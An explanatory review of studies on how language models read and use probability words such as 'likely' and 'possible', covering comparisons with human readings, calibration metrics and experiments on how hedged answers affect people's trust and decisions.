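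Small gaps between models and people are easier to detect because each model's answers vary little. For their main comparison, Tang and colleagues had 123 answers per expression from people and 15 from each model, one for each sentence. If a model gives nearly the same number for every sentence, and that number is slightly higher than what most people say, almost all 15 answers fall above the human median. A model's answers can vary only because the sentences differ, without the disagreement between people that spreads the human answers. The same lack of variety helps a model on Belem and colleagues' score, provided its usual answer is popular among people.

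The two groups also tested different models with different prompts, so their results can't show whether newer models read probability words better than GPT-4 did.

### Chinese prompts and gendered sentences

Tang and colleagues also translated 15 of their sentences into Chinese. They call the resulting differences minor in their introduction, but some are large. GPT-3.5's reading of "very good chance" changed by 15 points and GPT-4's by 10. For "we doubt", the readings changed by 65 and 40 points, respectively.

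Translation may explain the result for "we doubt". The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and someone who suspects that something is true thinks it fairly probable. Tang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they didn't collect the readings from Chinese speakers needed to test it. They compared ERNIE-4, a model that the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text, with the same Illinois survey and found a 40-point gap on "we doubt". Belem and colleagues object that probability words may mean different things in English and Chinese, in which case a model could differ from American students because it reads the Chinese correctly.

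Comparing models on the same Chinese prompts avoids this problem. ERNIE-4's median for "almost certain" differed from GPT-3.5's by 11.5 points and from GPT-4's by 7.5, so two models can read the same Chinese phrase differently.

The evidence on gender is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Tang and colleagues used ten sentences about a "he" or a "she", such as "She … takes the bus to work", and found almost no difference between the two pronouns. The one exception they mention is "probably", but even there GPT-4's medians were identical and the evidence for any difference was weak. Kejriwal wrote that changing "he" to "she" often made the models' estimates more rigid. Ballon wrote that a pronoun of either gender had this effect. That is closer to the preprint, in which the models gave a single number for several expressions.

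Even this difference may have little to do with gender, because the researchers changed the sentences along with the pronouns. The sentences with "he" or "she" describe personal habits such as taking the bus or reading before bed, while the neutral ones range from film festivals to military airfields. The answers may have varied less for the gendered sentences because those sentences are more alike.

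### What the model already believes

A model's own knowledge can distort its reading of someone else's words. To test this, Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about bosses and pets with 60 statements about well-known facts, half true and half false. A speaker might think it likely that New York is known as the Big Apple, or as the Big Orange. The question was still how probable the *speaker* thought each statement was, so its truth shouldn't have affected the answer.

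Whether a statement was true affected the models' readings much more than people's. The six best models gave average readings 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. The word doesn't specify how likely the speaker thinks the statement is, so the models probably used their own estimates. Proportional agreement with the human readings fell in all ten models, by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 points in a separate group of 89 people.

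The effect also appeared on 400 further statements from school science questions, where every model except Gemma (2B) gave significantly higher readings to the true ones, by 6 to 17 points. It persisted when Belem and colleagues took into account the full range of likely answers instead of only the model's most probable one. The difference in readings between true and false statements was then 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

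Whether a model should adjust a speaker's stated confidence depends on the task. Someone who wants to know whether New York is called the Big Orange should discount a speaker who confidently says it is. But a summary of what the speaker thinks becomes inaccurate if the model silently changes how confident the speaker sounds. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages. In one, scientists found it "probable" that humans are the main cause of climate change. In the other, they found it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" in the first headline, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" in the second. The second claim deserves more doubt, but a reader of the headlines would not know that the scientists in both passages were equally sure.

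The effect also complicates the comparison by Tang and colleagues, who asked the model for its own estimate of the event's probability. Given a statement that a museum "probably" gets crowded on weekends, a model that also used background information about museums was following instructions. Some of the difference between its estimates and the survey responses may therefore come from that information rather than from its interpretation of the word.

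### Asking for an explanation

Petridis and colleagues repeated their test and asked the models for a short explanation with each number. Each model's ten answers for a word usually became more alike, but the models differed more from one another. They still gave higher numbers than people do, and some of the smaller models moved further from the human averages for "possible" and "probable".

Explaining their answers caused some models to make new mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a value near zero, sometimes 50% for lack of context, and at least once 90% after reversing the scale. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a value of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

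Some large models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible" when they had to explain their answers, though they gave steady answers for nearly every other word. They may have used different human meanings of the word in different attempts. Petridis and colleagues had too few answers per model to test whether the answers fell into two groups, as people's do.

### From a number to a word and back

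A model can agree with people about what words mean and still choose its own words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues tested this with a round trip. They gave a model a number and asked for a word that describes it, then showed it that word in a separate query and asked for a number. If a model turns 80% into "likely" and later reads "likely" as 70%, the error is 10 points. In general,

round-trip error = |number given − number returned|

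For each model they averaged this error over 150 trips, five for each of 30 randomly drawn numbers.

Two independent random numbers between 0 and 100 are 33.3 points apart on average. A model that always answers 50, whatever the question, has a lower average error of 25, so Petridis and colleagues use 25 as the minimum standard.

Even a perfectly consistent model can't reach zero if it uses only a few words. Suppose it returns *k* different numbers, spread evenly over the scale. Each then covers a stretch of 100/*k* points, and the numbers in a stretch are on average a quarter of its width from the middle. The lowest achievable average error is therefore

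floor = (100/*k*) / 4 = 25/*k*

With ten different numbers, the floor is 2.5 points. Anything above the floor comes from inconsistency or from a poor choice of values.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Floor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
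| Gemma 4 (8B) | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the smallest error of the 19 models, and GPT-5.4 came closest to its own floor. The last four models in the table did worse than a model that always returns 50.

A model can miss that standard without answering at random. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's returned numbers 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled numbers gave an error as low as the real one. This almost never happened for Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano, so their answers depended on the number they were given. Only Mistral-7B's result was clearly compatible with chance, and Llama 3's was borderline. Both are open models, so the test does not support the paper's description, in its discussion, of a small group of models at chance level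 that includes proprietary ones.

Larger models were generally more consistent. The 26B version of Gemma 4 had an error of 7.6 points, compared with 20.7 for the 8B version, and GPT-4o had an error of 7.1, compared with 12.8 for GPT-4o-mini. There were too few models in each family to be sure that size was the cause.

Errors can arise when a model turns a number into words or when it turns the words back into a number. Given the same number five times, Gemma 4 (8B) produced about three different words, while GPT-5.4 almost always produced the same one. GPT-5.4-nano was about average in consistency, and its errors came mainly from turning words back into numbers.

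A model can have a small round-trip error and still use probability words differently from people. If a model described 40% as "likely" and read "likely" as 40%, its round-trip error would be zero, but its users would badly misunderstand it.

### Reading a word and writing it

Petridis and colleagues infer from their models' high readings that people will tend to underestimate the probability a model expresses when it writes "unlikely". The experiments don't establish this, because a model may use a word differently in its own answers than when asked to convert it to a probability.

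Suppose a model, when asked, reads "unlikely" as 25%, and people read it as 20%. If the model writes "unlikely" when its internal confidence is 25%, readers underestimate its confidence, as Petridis and colleagues expect. But if it writes "unlikely" when its internal confidence is 5%, as with the blood-pressure drug, the same readers overestimate it. The reading test gives the same result in both cases. People also give probability words different values as speakers and as listeners, so there is little reason to assume that a model means the same thing by a word when writing it as when reading it. The press claim about what chatbots mean by "likely" has the same weakness, since Tang and colleagues measured how models read the word in sentences given to them.

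The round-trip test is closer to writing because the model has to pick a word. But the researcher supplies the number that the word must express, whereas a model answering an ordinary question isn't given one.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 work out the probability from data. In one question, it saw the heights of 20 specimens and chose one of five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", to describe the chance that another specimen would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, which suggests a chance of 60%, so the correct choice was "maybe", which the researchers had defined as 41% to 61%.

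Across 360 such questions, GPT-4 did better than random choice on all four measures of consistency but scored well below perfect on most of them. It seemed to do best when its phrases only had to move in the right direction as the probability rose or fell, but this was largely because it repeated the same phrase throughout a series of questions, which the scoring rule allowed. Telling it to compute the probability first clearly improved only one measure, the share of questions where it picked the correct phrase.

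GPT-4 assigned "almost certain" and "highly likely" the same probabilities as the human medians, but it often failed to change its wording when the evidence changed. The experiment that tested its wording still differed from ordinary use, because it gave the model a fixed list of phrases and all the relevant data. To find out what a model means by "unlikely" in ordinary use, researchers have to collect answers in which the model chose the word itself and estimate its internal confidence in each.

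## Whether a model's uncertainty words match its confidence and its accuracy

To check how well a model uses probability words such as "unlikely", researchers need to know its internal confidence in each answer that contains one, a number for how sure the text sounds, and whether the answer was right. Correctness is usually the easiest to determine, because researchers can ask questions with known answers. They have to estimate the other two, and the result can depend on how they do it.

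### Estimating internal confidence

Most answers have several tokens, so a method based on token probabilities has to combine them. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a comparison of 80 models, multiply the probabilities and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

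The root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it also lets predictable tokens mask the model's uncertainty about an important one. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence, giving a probability of 30% to the one token that states a year and 99% to each of the others. The formula gives the whole sentence a score of 88%.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) describes a way to measure a model's confidence in a claim rather than in its wording. The researcher adds the word "True" after the model's answer and looks up the probability the model gives that token.

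Repeated sampling doesn't need token probabilities at all. Instead of counting how many answers agree, researchers can measure how widely the answers are spread, as *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) describes:

uncertainty = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that give answer *i*, and M is the number of different answers. The uncertainty score is 1 when the answers are evenly spread and close to 0 when nearly all agree. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two agree with each other, the score is 0.72. Subtracting this from 1 gives a "confidence" of 28% for an answer that the model gave eight times out of ten. The score can rank questions by how unsure the model is, but it has to be converted before it can be used as a probability.

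Sampling also requires deciding which answers agree. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that work from a model's text alone. Methods that used a second model to look for contradictions generally did slightly better than those that measured how similar the answers were overall. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because two answers can be very similar and still disagree about a date.

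### Turning a hedge into a number

Having people rate each answer comes closest to capturing what a reader would understand, but it is slow for thousands of answers. Many studies therefore use a *lookup table*, which gives each phrase a fixed value, typically its average human reading. The table is quick to use and always gives the same result, but it doesn't account for the rest of the sentence, which can shift people's readings by ten points or more.

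A *judge model* reads the whole answer and returns a number for how sure the answer sounds. It can handle phrasings that are missing from any list. However, Belem and colleagues found that models interpret the same word as less certain when it accompanies a false statement. A judge that recognises a wrong answer may therefore report more doubt than the wording conveys, making the model that wrote the answer look better calibrated than it is.

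### Four measures and one example

Suppose a model marks 200 answers with one of two expressions.

| Wording | Answers | Right | Reading | Verbal calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 100 | 62 | 70% | +8 points |
| Almost certain | 100 | 81 | 95% | +14 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

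In this example, each expression forms a group, and the probability readers take it to mean serves as the confidence. The two groups are equally large, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (8 + 14) / 2 = 11 points. When confidence is given as a number, researchers group the answers into bands, often ten. ECE uses the average within each group, so it misses errors that cancel out within a group, including disagreements between readers.

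The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* in an answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. A wrong answer marked "likely" adds 0.70² = 0.49 to the sum, while a wrong one marked "almost certain" adds 0.95² = 0.90. The average for all 200 answers is 0.208. A reader who ignored the wording and gave every answer the overall accuracy of 71.5% would score 0.204. The two expressions separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones, but they overstate the model's accuracy so much that using the overall accuracy for every answer gives a slightly better score.

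*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. If one picks a right answer and a wrong answer at random, it is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right one higher) + ½ P(tie)

A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the example, the right answer has the stronger wording in 38% of such pairs and the same wording in 48%, so the AUROC is 0.62.

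The formula for faithfulness uses expressed confidence *e* and internal confidence *k*:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |eᵢ − kᵢ|

If the model's internal confidence was 75% for every "likely" and 97% for every "almost certain", its faithfulness is 0.965. The text conveys the model's confidence almost perfectly, but readers' confidence in the answers is still off by 11 points. The plain average can also give too high a score to a model that is sure of nearly everything and never hedges. Averaging separately at each level of internal confidence avoids this.

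### Good ranking with poor calibration

A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the model's confidence scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it gives 95% to all of those and 85% to all the wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 45 points. Changing the probabilities that readers attach to the words can improve calibration without changing AUROC, if the order of the words stays the same. In the earlier example, if readers took "likely" to mean 60% and "almost certain" to mean 80%, the ECE would fall from 11 points to 1.5, and the AUROC would stay at 0.62.

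Two of Wang and Zhang's results, both based on a lookup table for hedges, show the same thing in real models. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered only 26% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining several facts. Its ECE was 64 points, so its wording must have sounded far too sure, but its AUROC was 0.72. GPT-5-mini answered 94% correctly on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. Its ECE was only 5 points, but its AUROC was 0.58. Its wording would give readers roughly the right overall impression but little help in finding the few wrong answers.

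Among the 80 models that Tao and colleagues compared, calibration and ranking were almost uncorrelated when confidence was inferred from hedges, so a developer who reports only one tells users very little about the other.

### Whether a word keeps its meaning for one model

Yona, Aharoni and Geva compared models' internal confidence with how decisive their answers would sound to people. They and several later groups found that models convey their confidence poorly. But a model could still use uncertainty words consistently in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, people would misunderstand it, but anyone who knew its habits could correct for them.

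Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' uncertainty words match their internal confidence, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one uncertainty expression per sentence. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling, then averaged it across sentences with the same expression. They kept only expressions that occurred at least ten times, and treated sentences without a hedge as sharing one expression.

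They then used these averages to predict a model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset or a different one. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread between expressions | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 11 points | 19 points | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.22 | 0.86 |
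| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For all 13 models, the predictions of confidence from uncertainty expressions were worse on other datasets. Using GPT-5's average confidence for each expression on one dataset to predict its confidence on another gave an average error of 26 points.

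Gemini-3.1-Pro has the smallest errors, but its words may not be the most informative. A model's confidence is easy to predict from its wording when nearly all its expressions stand for the same confidence. The fourth column shows how much the expressions differ, as the standard deviation of their average confidences divided by the mean of those averages. Gemini's spread is 0.08, so if its expressions had a mean confidence of 90%, a typical one would be within about 7 points of that mean. Liu and Cohan write that the spread runs from 0.17 to 0.29, but their table goes down to 0.08 for both Gemini 3 models.

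The spread may be small because the models were rarely unsure and so had little doubt to express. Liu and Cohan reply that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. This only partly answers the objection, because a range doesn't show how many sentences had low confidence.

The last column shows how closely the order of the expressions agreed between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most models scored well, but largely because unhedged sentences consistently had higher confidence than hedged ones. Without the unhedged sentences, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The main text gives this comparison for five models, and only the small Qwen3-1.7B kept its order. For most of these models, then, a reader learns more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

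The confidence a word stood for also depended on how hard the questions were. For seven of the 13 models, that confidence had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's accuracy on each dataset. "Likely" therefore tends to stand for more confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard exam. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tested seven models and found that the accuracy of answers containing a given word also varied between datasets. Within a dataset, estimates based on how often answers with each word had been correct were better calibrated than the models' numerical confidence. On other datasets, the same estimates were worse calibrated for six of the seven models.

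In the examples that Liu and Cohan plot, the expressions that models used with the highest internal confidence were also the ones where that confidence differed most from the confidence people read into them. Liu and Cohan suspect that models add some of these expressions automatically, regardless of their confidence. If a model writes "I think" before an answer that it gives every time it is sampled, readers infer doubt even though its answers don't vary.

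Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. In earlier work, this prompt had brought the confidence people would read in a model's wording closer to the model's internal confidence. In all four models Liu and Cohan tested, however, the internal confidence levels behind different expressions became more similar. For Llama3.1-8B, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

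### Hedges compared with numbers and token probabilities

A model's hedges may be useful even if they are inconsistent, as long as other measures of its confidence are worse. Tao and colleagues compared three measures on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. The measures were token probabilities, the model's confidence stated as a number, and the model's hedges as scored by a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick. They tested 80 models with between 0.6 billion and 671 billion parameters.

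Hedges came out best on both calibration and ranking, by roughly 10% over the next best method on average. Tao and colleagues conclude that hedges are a practical tool for estimating how reliable an answer is. Some of their other results concern the models more than the method:

- Larger models generally gave better confidence estimates, though the gains levelled off.
- Models that reason at length before answering had over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions.
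- Ranking was over 10% better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history and other subjects that depend more on knowledge.
- Accuracy was a poor guide. Qwen3-235B was about 15 points less accurate than models such as GPT-4.1, but its confidence estimates were among the best with all three methods.

Wang and Zhang's results were less favourable to hedges. They tested four ways of measuring a model's confidence from its own text, using four models and three datasets of open-ended questions. In three, the model states its confidence in numbers. The fourth converts the model's hedges to numbers, using a fixed value for each hedge. The table shows averages over all the models and datasets, first for one answer per question and then for five answers combined.

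| Source of confidence | AUROC, one answer | ECE, one answer | AUROC, five answers | ECE, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number after some reasoning | 0.72 | 23 points | 0.81 | 12 points |
| Numbers for two candidate answers | 0.75 | 21 points | 0.82 | 12 points |
| Numbers for several candidates, adding up to 100% | 0.77 | 14 points | 0.83 | 9 points |
| Hedges, from a lookup table | 0.70 | 25 points | 0.79 | 15 points |

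Hedges did worst on every average, though they were only slightly behind a single number. Combining five answers improved them more than switching to a single number would have. But on CoQA, where GPT-5-mini was already well calibrated, combining answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of its hedges from 5 to 10 points, probably because a few inconsistent answers lowered its confidence too far.

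Much of the disagreement between the two evaluations probably comes from how they turned hedges into numbers. A judge can take the whole answer into account, while a table gives "likely" the same value everywhere. But the judge may also have made the hedges look better than they are. It may have recognised wrong answers, and it tended to give low confidence to small models' answers that ignored the instructions or contained no uncertainty cues. Many of those answers were wrong, so the small models got good AUROC scores without expressing their doubt well. Tao and colleagues point this out and say they checked the judge only in a small experiment.

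One evaluation also used multiple-choice questions, while the other used open-ended ones. Neither shows that hedges are inherently better or worse than numbers. To tell whether a difference comes from the speaker or the scoring method, researchers would need to score the same answers with a judge, a table and human readers.

### Fitting the table to the model

If a table of human readings fits a model poorly, researchers can work out the values from the model's own record. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VOCAL.

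They first built a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. The data came from four publications, including Lichtenstein and Newman's survey and the synthesis by Vogel and colleagues. Because the original studies used different scales, the researchers took the midpoint of any ranges and converted a seven-point scale to probabilities. The table puts "likely" at 65.5%, "very likely" at 85.3% and "possible" at 46.4%. Mixing studies also produces some oddities, such as "absolutely certain" ranking below "certain", at 92% and 96%.

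They then gave models questions along with the list of expressions and told them to work uncertainty expressions naturally into their answers. An answer with several expressions gets the average of their values. To fit the values, VOCAL starts from the *cross-entropy* between an answer's confidence *c* and its outcome *y*:

loss = −y log c − (1 − y) log(1 − c)

The loss is small when a right answer has high confidence or a wrong one has low confidence. Suppose "likely" appears alone in 100 answers, of which 62 are right. If "likely" is assigned confidence c, the total loss is −62 log c − 38 log(1 − c), which is lowest at c = 0.62. The fitted value for an expression that always appears alone is therefore the accuracy of the answers that use it. When expressions appear together, the fit finds the values whose averages minimize the total loss across all the answers.

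Some expressions are too rare for a reliable estimate. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty for giving similar expressions different values:

penalty = γ Σ Wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between expressions i and j, and γ, 0.005 by default, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls a rare expression's value toward the values of similar expressions, while a common expression's value stays close to what its own data indicate.

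The weakness is that VOCAL measures how similar two phrases are by the three-unit sequences they share. The units are presumably letters, since most phrases have only one or two words. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six different sequences, so the penalty pulls these opposites towards each other. "Very likely" and "highly probable" share none, though they mean almost the same thing. The default penalty is weak enough that this should matter little for common words, but it could distort rare ones.

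### Where human values did worse than chance

With the human table, Duan and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.5, the level expected by chance, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.41, which means wrong answers tended to sound more certain than right ones.

VOCAL raised this figure to about 0.6. Most of that gain could come from reversing the ranking of the words, because reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.41 gives 0.59. The instruction to include uncertainty expressions may have partly caused the original failure, because a model that has to express doubt about a sum it can do easily will pick an expression for some reason other than doubt.

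In five of six comparisons, VOCAL also did better than two methods based on the token probabilities of a single answer. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of harder mathematics problems, VOCAL scored 0.715, compared with 0.567 for the better of the two. With GPT-4o on school science questions, it scored 0.700, compared with 0.663. The exception was GPT-4o on trivia questions, where VOCAL's 0.573 was nearly the same as the 0.575 from token probabilities. VOCAL was often competitive with methods that sample several answers, though some of those did better on trivia.

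The calibration results are harder to interpret. VOCAL's average ECE for GPT-4o across three datasets was 13 points, close to the best of the other methods. However, Duan and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 before calculating ECE, so the scores no longer represented observed accuracy. After a further correction that matches scores to accuracy while keeping their order, VOCAL had the lowest ECE, at 2.8 points. But the same correction reduced another method's ECE from 67 points to 3.6, so a low ECE after correction is little evidence that the original scores were well calibrated.

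### What GPT-4o's "likely" was worth

Duan and colleagues compare the human values with those fitted to GPT-4o on the science questions.

| Expression | Human value | GPT-4o's value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

They conclude that GPT-4o uses these expressions very differently from people, and the title of their paper comes from the value for "very likely". But the 11 values they publish for GPT-4o are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are rescaled ranks, not fitted probabilities. If so, the 0 for "likely" means that it ranked last, and GPT-4o may still have been right in many of the answers that contained it.

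The order is surprising because it puts "I think" well above "very likely". But VOCAL fits the words to whether answers are correct and doesn't measure the model's internal confidence. GPT-4o might write "very likely" when its confidence is low, as Duan and colleagues suggest, or it might be highly confident in those answers and wrong. The two cases need different remedies because only the second involves overconfidence.

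Using VOCAL also requires questions with known answers. The researchers took 300 from each dataset, and in one test AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 as training examples increased from 100 to 500. Values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others on the science questions, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. A hospital that wanted to know how often a model's "likely" diagnoses are right would still have to collect a few hundred diagnoses and check them.

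## How a model's wording changes people's trust and decisions

Even if a hospital knows how often a model is right when it writes "likely", its doctors may act on the answer, check it or ignore it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates *trust*, an attitude towards a source under uncertainty, from *reliance*, the choice to act on its answer. A doctor may distrust a model but follow it because she has no time to check, or trust it but look up the answer because a mistake would be serious. Ideally, people would rely on the answers that are right and check the ones that are wrong, so less reliance isn't necessarily better.

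### When a misread word costs something

Suppose that testing a patient for a disease costs 1 and missing the disease costs 4. The test always finds the disease, and treatment then prevents all the harm. If *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected losses are

without the test: 4*p*

with the test: 1

Testing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 25%.

Suppose a test costs 1 and a missed case of a disease costs 4. A well-calibrated model puts the probability of the disease at 28% and writes that it is "unlikely". The doctor takes this to mean 20% and skips the test. Over a hundred such patients, she saves 100 on tests but misses 28 cases on average, which cost 112.

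If the probability is 10% and she again takes the word to mean 20%, she correctly skips the test. Misreading the word leads to a worse decision only if the probability *p* and her reading fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the expected loss is then 4 × |*p* − 0.25|.

| Probability of disease | Doctor hears | Her choice | Expected loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 20% | no test | 1.12 | 1.00 |
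| 10% | 20% | no test | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 20% | no test | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 30% | test | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Misreading a probability does the most harm when the true probability is far from the decision threshold and the reading is on the other side. If the threshold is between 20% and 28%, hearing 10% as 20% does no harm because it doesn't change the decision. Hearing 28% as 20% is a smaller error that does change the decision, but it does little harm because the two options are almost equally good at 28%.

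The calculation requires a probability. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors can often assign a probability to a diagnosis but argue that other professional uncertainties resist quantification. Their example is a physician who wonders whether to document possible domestic abuse. A better estimate of the probability of abuse would not settle how she should weigh the patient's safety against the value of a record.

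### What people conclude from a model's explanations

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its text. UC Irvine (2025) announced that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are.

In the main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants saw the models' default explanations.

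The table compares their estimates with the models' internal confidence. The "matched" columns come from a second experiment, in which the wording reflected the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people, default | ECE, people, matched | AUROC, model | AUROC, people, default | AUROC, people, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
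| PaLM2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When people read the default explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the calibration error came from people being too confident in the model.

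The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that low and high model confidence would be about equally common. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those the participants saw, so a person who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. Question selection can't be the whole explanation, because people's estimates were furthest off for PaLM2, which did about as well on the selected questions as on the full set (50% and 51%). Nor does it explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

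### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest, which gave only the answer and the phrase, had about nine.

People's confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the uncertainty phrase alone, with no good evidence of a difference.

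To test the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of answers worded as "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

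The reported improvement is somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure it. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 20.3 points and AUROC averaged 0.65, both still better than with the default explanations. No participant used a model whose wording was matched throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat such a model once they were used to it.

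When Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be unsure, it sometimes invented reasons for doubt as well as changing the phrase that expressed its confidence. In one example, it endorsed a different answer. They therefore ran another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and found similar results.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to correct an answer they had reason to doubt. The doctor in the invented case, by contrast, can order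 a test.

### Hedges on medical questions

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional search engine. These answers were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

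Three groups saw answers, half of which were right. One group saw no hedges. The other two saw a hedge on half the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
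| No AI | 58.4%* | 74.2% |

*How often their answers happened to match the AI's, which they never saw.

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found a significant difference only in people's willingness to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy. Willingness on a five-point scale was 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none.

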